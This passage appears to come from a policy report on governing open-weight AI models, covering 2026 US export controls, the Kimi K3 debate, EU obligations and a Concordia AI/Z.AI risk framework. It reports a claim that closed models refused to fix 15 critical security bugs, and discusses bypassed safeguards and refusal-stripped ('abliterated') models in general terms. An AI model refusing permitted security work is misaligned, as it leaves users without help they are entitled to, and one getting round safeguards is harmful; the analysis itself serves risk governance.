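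American policy had been favourable to open weights. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, recommended preserving the existing openness of model weights. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, welcomed this and said many of the proposed restrictions lacked concrete evidence.

By the summer of 2026 the government was much more willing to intervene, but at first it targeted closed American models. Forlini reports that in June the Trump administration imposed export controls that stopped Anthropic from distributing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after hearing that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards against hacking. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its safeguards.

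Kimi K3 then divided opinion around the administration. While officials considered sanctions on Chinese developers, Sacks accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". He also said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that this was one developer's claim, not the result of a recognised test. The industry's open letter against a ban followed within days.

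The two American episodes show that a government's options depend heavily on who has the weights. Officials blocked Anthropic's models with an order to one company and later lifted the restrictions. They cannot recall a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. They could forbid American companies to host or use it, but companies that would misuse the model are also less likely to obey.

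A ban would also be expensive for them. The bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models over the next year.

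Rules that apply before release are more promising. In its 2024 comments to the US government, OpenAI proposed that developers of very expensive models should assess catastrophic risks whether or not they intend to publish the weights, and that smaller developers should be exempt. For an open model, it said the tests should include fine-tuning the model as an attacker might.

The European Union already has requirements of this kind. According to Tse and colleagues, the AI Act's Code of Practice requires providers of openly licensed general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

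These duties are easier to enforce before a release than afterwards. A regulator can ask Moonshot for its test results if the company wants to do business in Europe. But Moonshot cannot report an incident involving a private copy it doesn't know about, and a person who removes the model's refusals and uploads the result anonymously is unlikely to take on a provider's duties.

Kimi K3 is therefore good evidence that one country cannot decide alone whether near-frontier weights become public. Its effect on anyone's policy is less clear. It appeared on the same day as the Hugging Face disclosure, and Sacks used both to make the same argument, so their effects are hard to separate.

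### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Z.AI, the developer of the model that helped Hugging Face, later wrote its risk management framework with Concordia AI. Tse and colleagues adapted an earlier framework for AI in general, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. Many of the safeguards in that document depend on the developer's control over access, such as checks on users' identities and filters on an API. The new version keeps the same six stages but replaces the measures that stop working once people have the weights:

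| Stage | What the developer should do for an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | List the kinds of misuse and accident that openness makes worse |
| Risk thresholds | Set limits with a wider margin of safety |
| Risk analysis | Try to remove the safeguards, and compare the model with existing tools |
| Risk evaluation | Put the release in the green, yellow or red zone |
| Risk mitigation | Rely mainly on measures that work before release, such as filtering the training data |
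| Risk governance | Share responsibility with the companies that host, adapt and use the model |

The thresholds depend on four dimensions. "Deployment environment" is where people use the model and what oversight they have. "Threat source" is who or what might cause harm, from ordinary users who copy a published jailbreak to groups with as much money and expertise as a developer. "Enabling capability" is what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible. For an open model, this includes anything a well-resourced group could bring out by fine-tuning. "Societal resilience" is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover. A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb.

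Suppose two models are equally good at breaking into hospital equipment, but one is closed and the other is open. The closed model's developer can block suspicious requests and close accounts. Anyone can use the open model unobserved, and one skilled team can remove its refusals and share the result. Because an open model is available to more possible attackers in a less controlled environment, Tse and colleagues want developers to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability. They add that the difference between a model with and without its safeguards grows with the model's size, so a developer should consider this difference before training begins.

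The framework sets no numerical limits. Tse and colleagues want an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension, which gives developers a lot of discretion, especially over resilience. Tse and colleagues accept that the same model may be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. But an open release reaches every society at once, including those whose hospitals have the oldest equipment, and the framework has no rule for deciding which society's resilience developers should use in their judgement.

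The amount of scrutiny depends on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, a model at the same level needs standardised tests, and a model well below them needs only light measures. This keeps demands on small developers low, but it also means that a given ability will attract less scrutiny as closed models improve, even if it is just as dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly correct for this by asking developers to periodically review whether the total risk calls for a different threshold.

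The framework does not bind Z.AI. Three of its eight contributors work for the company, but it is written as advice to developers in general. It does not commit Z.AI to applying the stages to its next model, and there is no outside body to decide a model's zone and no penalty for a developer that ignores the result.

Tse and colleagues present the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an illustration of their advice, but Z.AI announced that release in August 2026, before the framework was finished, since the framework cites a document from mid-September. The release shows that Z.AI was willing to wait two weeks for more tests, but not that the framework would make it wait longer. Tse and colleagues also do not assign GLM-5.3 to a zone. By their own standard, Z.AI should have judged the model with its refusals removed, a version that Anthropic's researchers later produced.

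Some of the advice also depends on other companies. Tse and colleagues expect hosting platforms to check users' identities and monitor use once the weights are public. But a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated", a common label for versions without refusals, finds more than 8,000 models, which suggests that the platform is not yet much of a barrier.

A convincing test of the framework would be a model that Z.AI considered too dangerous to publish even though a competitor had already released something similar. Outsiders could judge the decision only if Z.AI published the zone it chose and its test results for the modified model.
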